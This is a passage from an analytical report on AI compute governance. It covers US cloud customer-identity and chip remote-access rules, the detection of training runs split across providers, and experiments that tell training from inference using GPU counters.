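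Biden's order had three reporting duties that depended on compute. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Commerce Department was to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

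The duty to report a cluster began at 10²⁰ operations a second, for machines with fast links between them. About 101,000 H100s reach that speed at their 16-bit peak. At 34% utilisation, a cluster just below the threshold could finish a 10²⁶-operation run in 34 days without anyone having to report the cluster. Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

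On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft cloud rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that mostly concerned customer identity. Providers would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. They would also have had to verify the identities of foreign customers, including any individual who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed the same procedures, and a provider with evidence that a reseller was failing to apply them would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

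For AI, a provider had to file a report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The deadline was 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* says the report included the customer's identity, the compute, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the model's weights.

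The draft did not require providers to classify workloads. But it defined knowledge broadly, so a company that was aware of a high probability of such training, or deliberately avoided finding out, could be liable to civil or criminal penalties. This would have given providers a reason to look at their readings, but no method for interpreting them. The government proposed the record keeping and identity checks from Heim and colleagues' scheme but never tried comparing declarations with measurements.

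President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the duties on foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect, so the Commerce Department could still have finished the identity rules. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a copy from March 2025, lists the proposal as not enacted. Attention in Washington has since turned to export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Congress was debating the Remote Access Security Act in May 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department treat remote access to compute as an export and make cloud companies verify that their buyers and end users are unrestricted or licensed.

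### Objections from industry and on privacy

Much of the opposition came from companies that had little to do with AI, because the draft covered almost any service that rents out processing, storage or networking, including proxy services and the networks that deliver web pages quickly. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses, users who value their privacy, and national security.

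Heim and colleagues avoid most of this objection by narrowing the scope. They would check only customers who rent enough compute to develop or deploy frontier AI. These are mainly large companies, and the cost of an identity check is trivial compared with the price of tens of thousands of chips. This would do little about hackers, who need only a few cheap servers for a short time. The Commerce Department addressed both problems in one rule, which exposed the AI provisions to complaints about the much broader provisions aimed at hackers.

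Several commenters on an earlier outline of the rule warned that malicious users were savvy enough to get past identity checks. ITIF, a technology think tank, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective. The Commerce Department responded to the earlier comments mainly by letting each provider design checks to suit its own risks, or apply for an exemption if it had good security practices. This does more to address the cost of the checks than the problem of false identities. Heim and colleagues admit that customers can fake much of their information and that AI makes convincing documents easier to produce. They propose investigating a few large customers thoroughly, which seems more promising than a light check on everyone.

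Companies also feared losing business. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports the argument that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. Some commenters wanted the Commerce Department to drop the disclosure requirements, and others asked it to cover fewer products and providers. The draft did not treat foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers, so some customers might have avoided the checks by moving to a foreign subsidiary of the same provider. Heim and colleagues agree that a country acting alone would drive customers away, and suggest an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering. There is also a security argument for keeping foreign customers on American clouds. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese technology companies' use of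 these clouds gives the US government insight into the companies and leverage over them later.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Heim and colleagues reply that European data protection law mainly protects individuals, whereas frontier customers are companies. They add that providers could report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But checking a company's owners means collecting personal data about individuals. The Commerce Department made some concessions to privacy by limiting access to staff who need the records and dropping the verification of national identity numbers.

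Foreign customers may still worry about what else the US government could obtain. Heim and colleagues cite 2022 surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Europe's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and privacy groups had announced a challenge to their replacement. Heim and colleagues suggest having providers report European customers to those customers' own governments instead, which could share some information with Washington. This would probably reduce the legal conflict, but it requires an agreement with each ally.

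Providers also needed to know what to report. The draft left the technical definition of a large model to a later decision, and ChinaTalk objected that cloud companies would need one they could measure in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Cloud Wars* made nearly the opposite complaint about Biden's order, that evaders who know the exact number of operations know how far they can go. ChinaTalk has the better case, because honest providers cannot comply with a limit they do not know. To deal with customers who stay just below the limit, a regulator can ask providers to record much smaller workloads and add them up.

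### Splitting a run among providers

Workloads are hard to add up when a developer splits them across several accounts or providers, a practice called compute structuring. The name comes from money laundering, where criminals divide a large payment into smaller ones that banks do not have to report. A developer could train for a month with one provider, save the partly trained weights, and continue with another. It could also train with several providers at once and combine the results at intervals.

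Heim and colleagues argued that a well-placed compute threshold would make it impractical to split a training run among providers to stay below it. If the threshold is just above the compute used for today's models and each generation needs ten times the compute of the last, a developer would need more than ten providers. The argument is weaker now because two providers are enough to keep each part of a 1.5 × 10²⁶-operation run below a threshold of 10²⁶, and Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models showed that a developer can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

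*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a more detailed method, which starts by classifying each workload. If the customer declares a workload as training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise the provider compares the workload's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines with fixed limits. A workload above all three limits counts as training, one above some of them as potentially training, and one below all of them as something else. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, to catch fragments of a larger run.

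The next stage covers everything a customer has run. An algorithm adds up suspicious workloads that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate of operations is too high, somebody inspects the customer. Five consecutive workloads of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would each stay below a threshold of 10²⁶, but their total would reach it and trigger an inspection.

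Adding up a customer's compute across providers works only if the providers share their records, directly or through a central body, and can tell which accounts belong to the same customer. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, which would make sharing manageable. They propose that providers use identifiers instead of legal names. If a customer used shell companies, its total would be incomplete unless identity checks uncovered their common owner, so the method depends on the kind of ownership rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

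Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist reply that a disguise can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make a training run look like a chatbot, but it does not reduce the operations the run needs, so the workload still exceeds the limits. This is a good answer on detection, but the limits are based on size, and a large chatbot exceeds them too. Somebody still has to find out which of the flagged customers are training, which requires the reliable classification that Rahman and Tajdari have in mind.

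The number of flags could be large. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit set low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in three years takes about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed. The customer with 1,000 H100s described earlier is almost exactly at that limit. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect few customers at this scale and consider a missed training run worse. But a site like New Carlisle has enough power for at least 500 customers of that size.

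Splitting a training run into parallel parts leaves traces in network traffic because the parts have to exchange updates, though newer algorithms do this much less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose sites synchronised only every 38 minutes. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B synchronised as often, with two bytes per weight and no compression, each site would send 810 gigabytes every time, or about 2.8 million gigabytes in 90 days. A text chatbot would send far less, so a provider that meters outgoing data should notice the difference. According to the paper, developers can delay the exchanges to hide their regular pattern, and detection will be hard if providers do not share information.

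Seferis and Fist note that their method fails when the parts of a model need to exchange almost no data during training. For example, a developer might train specialised sections of a model separately and join them at the end. Researchers had tried this only on models much smaller than frontier models.

A developer can also avoid large providers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who spreads a run the size of Llama's over groups of at most 16 H100s, linked by ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. At 34% utilisation, the developer would need about 900 groups to finish in 90 days. Sending one uncompressed copy of the weights over one of these connections would take 18 hours, so the developer would have to compress its updates heavily or exchange them rarely. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion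 weights across continents. He also cites the sceptic Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" that nobody could govern without controlling all of it. The largest runs still use huge sites, so Mueller's claim goes too far, but the records of a few big providers will be less useful if those runs disperse.

Inference is easier to spread out than training, because separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments could together use as much compute as a large one without any of them reaching a threshold.

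### Providers that would check themselves

The scheme assumes that the provider and the developer are different companies, but Google builds datacentres for its own models and Meta trains on its own clusters. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies keep the same records as cloud providers, and Heim and colleagues would not let a company avoid the requirements by describing its use as internal. These measures would produce the records, but nobody independent of the company would be checking them.

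Close partnerships raise a milder form of the same problem. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and each has supplied its partner with compute. A provider that profits from its customer's models has less reason to report a suspicious run. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, although its concern was competition. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could license large compute providers only if they are sufficiently independent of their customers, or use antitrust law to limit the closest partnerships. For companies that develop models on their own compute, separation would mean breaking them up, so inspections are more realistic.

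Heim and colleagues also mention a chip registry, in which companies would have to report every sale or transfer of advanced chips. A regulator could then calculate a developer's theoretical compute budget without relying on the developer's own records. A company with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. That is enough for thirty training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, but the company could also have used all its chips to serve customers and trained nothing.

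## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Since 19 November 2026, US export law has restricted how much AI computing power datacentres in other countries can rent to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, introduced the restriction. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while the bureau collects comments. The bureau administers export controls for the Commerce Department and also wrote the 2024 draft on cloud customers' identities. Its new rule depends mainly on who the customer is and how many chips the customer can use, both of which a provider can look up in its own records.

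The rule responds to Chinese companies renting AI computing power abroad, a practice that grew as the United States tightened its chip controls. In October 2023 the bureau barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording did not expressly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

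The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control where the chips went. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists the rule's three tiers: 18 allies, a bottom tier of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and everyone else. Exporters could have sent chips to the allies under a general exception. For many other countries, the bureau would normally have approved licences up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A company could also have got a single authorisation to build datacentres around the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

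Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The November rule formally repeals most of the earlier rule and replaces its national caps with a limit on what a datacentre can provide to particular customers.

### Five conditions for a licence

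Suppose the customer with 1,000 H100s is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, and it wants to rent them from a datacentre in Japan. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, whoever supplies the chips to the datacentre needs a licence if five conditions are all met.

The first condition is that the goods are on the control list, which includes advanced AI chips such as the H100, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. US controls often don't apply to a foreign-made product if US parts make up only a small share of its value. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this exemption is unavailable here if a company knows of a prohibited use, so assembling the servers in a third country does not avoid the controls.

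Second, the supplier must have "knowledge" of where the chips are going and what the datacentre will do with them. As in the 2024 draft, being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge.

The third condition is that the chips must be going to a datacentre, or a group of linked ones, outside the United States. National Law Review interprets the text as excluding American datacentres because nobody has exported the chips inside them. The same customer could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without its provider needing a licence under this section.

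Fourth, the datacentre must provide access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips in question. A thousand H100s total 15.8 million, so the example meets this condition.

The last condition is that this access goes "to or for" a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. About two dozen countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore customer meets this condition because of its parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the word "for" extends the rule to customers with no Chinese owners if they train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A datacentre would therefore need information about its customers' customers, which its billing records do not contain.

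The bureau decides each licence application on its merits. None of the five conditions depends on whether the chips are training a model or running one, because the bureau is worried about both. For most customers, it therefore doesn't have to tell the two apart, which is the hardest problem in checking compute.

The conditions also apply after delivery. If the Japanese datacentre buys its chips for local customers and rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore company a year later, the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although no chip has moved. The datacentre itself then needs the licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

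### Twelve million TPP in chips and in operations

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones, and either way the answer is about 15,800. National Law Review uses the more exact figure of 15,832, which gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

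or 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which has 72 chips in a rack, five racks are enough to exceed the threshold. In guidance from May 2025, the bureau had told exporters to look closely at datacentres above 10 megawatts. The new threshold corresponds to roughly one megawatt of H100s.

The number of operations a customer can get from this capacity depends on how long it keeps the chips. If 760 H100s run for a year at 40% utilisation, they perform

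760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is just under the European threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers on chips with the same TPP and at the same utilisation, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

The American rule limits capacity, whereas the European and Californian laws measure consumption. Similarly, a house's electricity connection has a maximum in kilowatts, but its usage is charged in kilowatt-hours. One customer can have more capacity than another but consume less.

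| Rental | Capacity (TPP) | Operations at 40% utilisation | Above 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s for three years | 11.9 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 750 H100s for one year | 11.9 million | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 15.8 million | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s for one day | 158 million | 3.4 × 10²³ | Yes |

A customer who uses 750 chips for three years performs about 80 times as many operations as one who uses 10,000 chips for a day, but only the second customer exceeds the limit.

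A capacity limit is much easier to apply. The datacentre can check it by counting chips when it signs the contract, without making any assumption about utilisation. The limit also works reasonably well against frontier training, because 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. It restricts the use of finished models less. By the earlier estimate, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer, so even at 10% utilisation, 758 H100s could produce around 65 million such answers a day.

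The threshold of 12 million TPP is low compared with those in earlier American rules. President Biden's order required companies to report clusters from 10²⁰ operations a second, over 130 times the speed that 12 million TPP represents at 16-bit precision. The Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send each customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Because that limit applied to annual shipments, a customer could have built up a larger stock over several years. The new limit covers all the computing power a restricted company can access at once, regardless of when the datacentre bought the chips.

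### Several sites and several customers

To prevent providers from avoiding the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a whole. A provider that offers a Chinese company 500 H100s in Japan and 500 in Germany through one pooled service exceeds the threshold.

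The company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for 7,000 in all. No provider would exceed 12 million TPP or know about the other nine. This is compute structuring, and the rule provides no way to count the sites' chips together as long as the sites stay separate. If the company connected them with its own software to train one model, the sites might become "linked" without the operators knowing, unless an operator noticed the traffic.

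Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule also does not settle whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together, for example when ten Chinese companies each rent 700 H100s in the same building. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to prove, but it would limit cloud companies' ability to move work to whichever machines are free, which is partly how they make money.

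The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) met this difficulty in its first opinion on cloud computing, which accepted that certain limits on who could access a computer were impractical in a cloud because nobody could tell which of many machines a given user was on. Today's customers who reserve whole clusters are easier to track. For customers who share a pool of chips, the operator has to decide whether "access" means the number of chips a customer could use, the most it ever used at once, or the average number it used.

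### Duties on sellers and datacentres

The 2024 draft would have required American cloud companies to check their customers. Under the new rule, a chip seller must find out how a foreign datacentre checks its customers and be able to give that information to the bureau. The datacentre's checks must cover whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer.

This is broader than the licence condition, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The bureau wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But a seller that discovers a large Chinese shareholder in a company run from Singapore may not know whether that shareholder makes the company a restricted customer.

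If the datacentre can't or won't provide enough information, that is a red flag for the seller. The bureau will then presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes a power to notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular goods or customers.

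A seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient in writing that a later switch to restricted use would need the bureau's authorisation. It must also tell the recipient to follow the bureau's guidance on customer checks. The notice is easy to give and makes it harder for a datacentre to claim later that it didn't know the rules. However, the seller has no technical way to detect a switch because it cannot see the datacentre's accounts.

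Under a separate part of the rule, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on to prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the reports' contents: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. For these recipients, the reports are something like the chip registry that Heim and colleagues suggested. They record deliveries, so they would not show that a datacentre had changed its customers.

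Datacentres that already served restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. The duty covers datacentres that provide a "significant" volume of compute. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale think the bureau probably means the 12 million threshold. An operator with a large Chinese customer therefore needs the bureau to process its application in time, and the bureau may refuse it.

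### An exemption based on declared use

The rule exempts only one type of workload, the "commercial recommender system", which is software that selects the products or videos shown to each user. A datacentre may provide a restricted company with any amount of compute for this purpose. The bureau does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. Chinese-owned shopping and video apps with users abroad are the most likely to benefit.

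To qualify, the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A system that generates anything new, such as text, images or software, does not qualify. The supplier must file a report with the bureau. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the report must identify the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks the supplier carried out. Those checks can consist of questions and documents. As the law firms describe it, the filing does not involve measuring the workload.

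The supplier cannot easily confirm the claim. A chip manufacturer sees nothing once the servers are running. The datacentre's operator has billing records and some readings from the hardware, but these do not identify the program. In 2008, the company that asked the bureau for its first opinion on cloud computing said that a provider could not see which application a customer was running.

Better measurements would help only partly. Companies retrain their recommenders on new data about what users clicked, so detecting training would not prove that the customer had lied. The operator would have to show that the model being trained was not a recommender. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables, which might give them a recognisable pattern. But some companies now build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as a language model, and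 those would be much harder to tell apart from a chatbot.

The word "exclusively" makes the problem worse. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for a recommender and secretly used 1,000 of them to train a language model, it would lose the exemption, but the account's average readings would hardly change. The operator would have to keep checking machines individually, because the customer could switch chips between workloads at any time.

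Katten recommends that datacentres ask customers to state what they will use the chips for, and that contracts include rights to audit, suspend and terminate. An audit right is more useful than the filing because it gives the operator grounds to ask for the customer's code or logs when something looks odd, though the customer can still choose what to show. In the terms used earlier, the recommender filing is a mark that a supplier enters based on a declaration, and it deserves about as much trust as the declaration.

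Operators cannot yet be sure that the exemption will last. Katten points out that the bureau's introduction to the rule gives datacentres 90 days to continue serving recommenders before they need a licence, while the rule itself exempts them. The firm advises confirming the exemption before relying on it.

### The dispute over legal authority

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules. In a 2009 opinion to one company, it reasoned that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It also said the company did not generally have to ask about a customer's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) cited this position when a company asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

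The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the bill has not become law. It was still in a Senate committee in March. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes one of the bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, as saying that under current law the bureau "has no authority to require a license". WilmerHale reports that the bureau supported the bill, and infers that the bureau thought it needed the power it would grant.

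The bureau now calls its rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The bureau already requires a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company is located elsewhere, and it argues that letting the same company use the chips remotely would defeat the purpose of that requirement. Formally, the rule still regulates the movement and use of chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), reads the rule as narrowing the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

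The bureau's argument is strongest when a datacentre is buying new chips, because the chips are being exported and the bureau has long imposed conditions on what buyers do with exported goods. It is weaker when the chips are already installed and only the tenant changes. The regulations give the bureau some support here, because they define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. But if a new tenant counts as a change of end use, it is hard to see what part of the 2009 opinion would still apply to these chips. The 90-day licences are even harder to justify because, as WilmerHale note, the rule does not identify which prohibition they would lift.

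The bureau has also reinterpreted the October 2023 control. It now says that sending chips "for an entity" in China always included sending them to a datacentre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's statements about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with the bureau's support for a bill that would give it authority over remote access.

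The 50% test and the 12 million threshold cover different datacentres. A site with 500 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese company is over 50% but far below the threshold. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese customer can exceed the threshold by renting less than 1% of the chips. Nvidia has reportedly capped Chinese customers' share at 49%. If that means a share of a datacentre's compute, the cap would satisfy the older 50% test, but Chinese customers could still exceed the new 12 million threshold at any site with more than about 1,550 H100s.

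### Industry's objections and the government's case

Lawyers who advise the industry mostly complain about cost and uncertainty. WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and observe that the rule has no exception for datacentres that American companies run abroad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to struggle to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and warn that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they need. An operator may have to renegotiate with a customer that has reasons to keep its clients confidential.

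The government's position is that the location of hardware should not decide who benefits from it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presents the rule as bringing protection against remote use into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule's introduction mentions weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of the compute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. The bureau described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale takes this description as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

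The rule rests on a sound argument, that an embargo on chips achieves little if the embargoed companies can rent them abroad. The same argument makes the omission of American datacentres look odd. One possible defence is that the US government can more easily monitor and cut off a Chinese customer who rents chips in Virginia than one who rents them in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act would remove the distinction by letting the bureau control remote access to chips inside the United States as well.

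A low threshold is defensible despite the industry's complaints. A Chinese developer could hardly train a frontier model on 758 H100s, but it could combine many such rentals, and the military uses that worry the bureau may need far less compute. The burden falls on ordinary companies with Chinese parents and on the datacentres that serve them. Whether that burden is reasonable depends on how readily the bureau grants licences, and it had published no record of that in the rule's first weeks.

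The bureau also needs help from other governments, since most of the datacentres are outside its reach. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that datacentres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could reveal chips that a datacentre imported but never switched on, perhaps because it had sent them elsewhere. Neither figure would show who rents the chips.

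## Telling training from inference by a chip's counters and supply current

A cloud provider can check a customer's declaration only if someone can recognise training without reading the customer's code. Earlier research showed that this is possible when the training isn't disguised, and three experiments in 2026 tested it on disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari read the counters built into the chips, while Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but recorded only permitted work, then looked for anything that differed from it.

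### What training does to a chip

The three phases of a training step load the chip differently. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) timed the phases for six language models on a server with four Nvidia A100s. The forward pass took 29% to 34% of the time and the backward pass 58% to 65%, roughly in proportion to the number of operations in each. The weight update and the exchange of data between chips together took 3% to 11%.

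The backward pass uses most of the energy in training, but it is hard to recognise by itself because it consists of large matrix multiplications, as the forward pass does. The extra energy does not identify training either, because an observer who measures only energy does not know how much text the chip processed. A busy chatbot could use as much energy as a training run by processing three times as much text. Comparing how much arithmetic a workload does for each byte it moves to or from memory does not help much. When Rahman and Tajdari tried this on 286 inference set-ups, 101 fell within the range of training. A classifier therefore needs data on how the load changes over time.

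The weight update is short but leaves the clearest trace. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) explains that the update's speed depends on how fast the chip can move data, because the update involves very little arithmetic. For each weight, the chip performs roughly a dozen operations and moves about 16 bytes to or from its memory, which comes to 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. An H200 can move at most about 4,250 gigabytes a second, so the update takes at least 30 milliseconds. In that time the chip could perform about 3 × 10¹³ operations at its peak speed, but the update needs only about 10¹¹. Most of the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle, and the current drops until the next forward pass begins.

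The two phases of inference also differ. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and processes many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. In decode, the model writes its answer, and memory speed limits how fast it can do so because the chip has to fetch the weights again for every new token. A chip running prefill looks much like one running the forward pass of training, and some classifiers confuse the two.

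### Nine counters read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine of the counters built into Nvidia's chips. Software can read these counters without slowing the workload. The nine track how busy the cores and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data the chip sends to and receives from the rest of the machine.

The researchers read these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, in machines with up to eight GPUs. Training made up 867 of the runs, and they tried to disguise it in 421 of those. Inference made up 352. In the remaining 185, the chips were idle or doing other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

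Software turned each 30-second window of readings into 166 statistics, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified the window as training or not. It was 98.2% accurate. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Accuracy was almost the same with 5-second windows. A classifier trained on data from eight GPU models was over 99% accurate on the ninth, but one trained on data from a single consumer GPU often failed on datacentre chips.

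Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between evading and monitoring for five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. Some changed how busy the chip was or how much memory it used, and others imitated different programs or mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work detected less than a fifth of the training under a few of these disguises. After they retrained it on a particular disguise, it detected all the training hidden that way.

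A real monitor's classifier would probably have been trained on some disguises but not on one an evader had just invented. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari held back one family of disguises at a time. The average detection rate was 92.2%, and at least 99.6% for training spread over several GPUs. In the last round they let the evader study the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87%. The worst result was for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, when the evader mixed it with a lot of inference.

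The researchers describe this last round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. It is more plausible for a government hiding a national project than for a cloud customer. But LoRA changes only a small part of what a model has learned, so it is a poor way to train a frontier model from scratch, and the weakness matters more for rules that cover fine-tuning.

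A meter at the wall socket gave further evidence in some cases. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with the whole machine's power draw. The difference was 68 to 80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with several of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. A monitor that reads only the GPU's counters would miss the extra draw.

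The experiments used at most one machine with eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. None of the inference runs served many users at once, as a commercial chatbot does. This omission is probably more serious than the small number of chips, because a provider would use the classifier mainly to check customers who say they are serving a chatbot.

### Why most flags would be wrong

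A false-alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but hidden training is presumably rare, so most of the flags would fall on honest customers. If 1 workload in 1,000 is undeclared training, the share of flags that are correct is

(0.001 × 0.989) / (0.001 × 0.989 + 0.999 × 0.0306) ≈ 3%.

Out of 100,000 workloads, 100 would be undeclared training, and the classifier would flag 99 of them. It would also flag 3,057 of the other 99,900.

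The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common undeclared training is. If 1 workload in 10 were undeclared training, 78% of the flags would be correct. The number of false flags also depends on how many customers the provider checks. A provider that checked only its 200 largest customers would have about six false flags in each round, which its staff could settle with a few phone calls. A provider that checked every small customer automatically would need a large department to settle its false flags.

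Repeated checks help if their errors are independent. Each flag multiplies the odds that the workload is training by 0.989 / 0.0306, or about 32. If the chance started at 1 in 1,000, it would rise to about 50% after two independent flags and 97% after three. However, a chatbot whose readings resemble training will probably still resemble it a minute later. A different kind of evidence, such as how much data the customer exchanges with the internet, would add more than another 30 seconds of the same readings.

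The 3.06% also applies to single 30-second windows, of which there are 2,880 in a day. An honest user's chip would therefore be flagged about 88 times a day, so continuous monitoring needs a rule for combining flags. The classifier gives a probability for each window. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator could flag at a lower probability than a cloud provider, which has more reason to avoid offending its customers, but a lower cutoff would produce more false alarms.

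### A probe that belongs to the verifier

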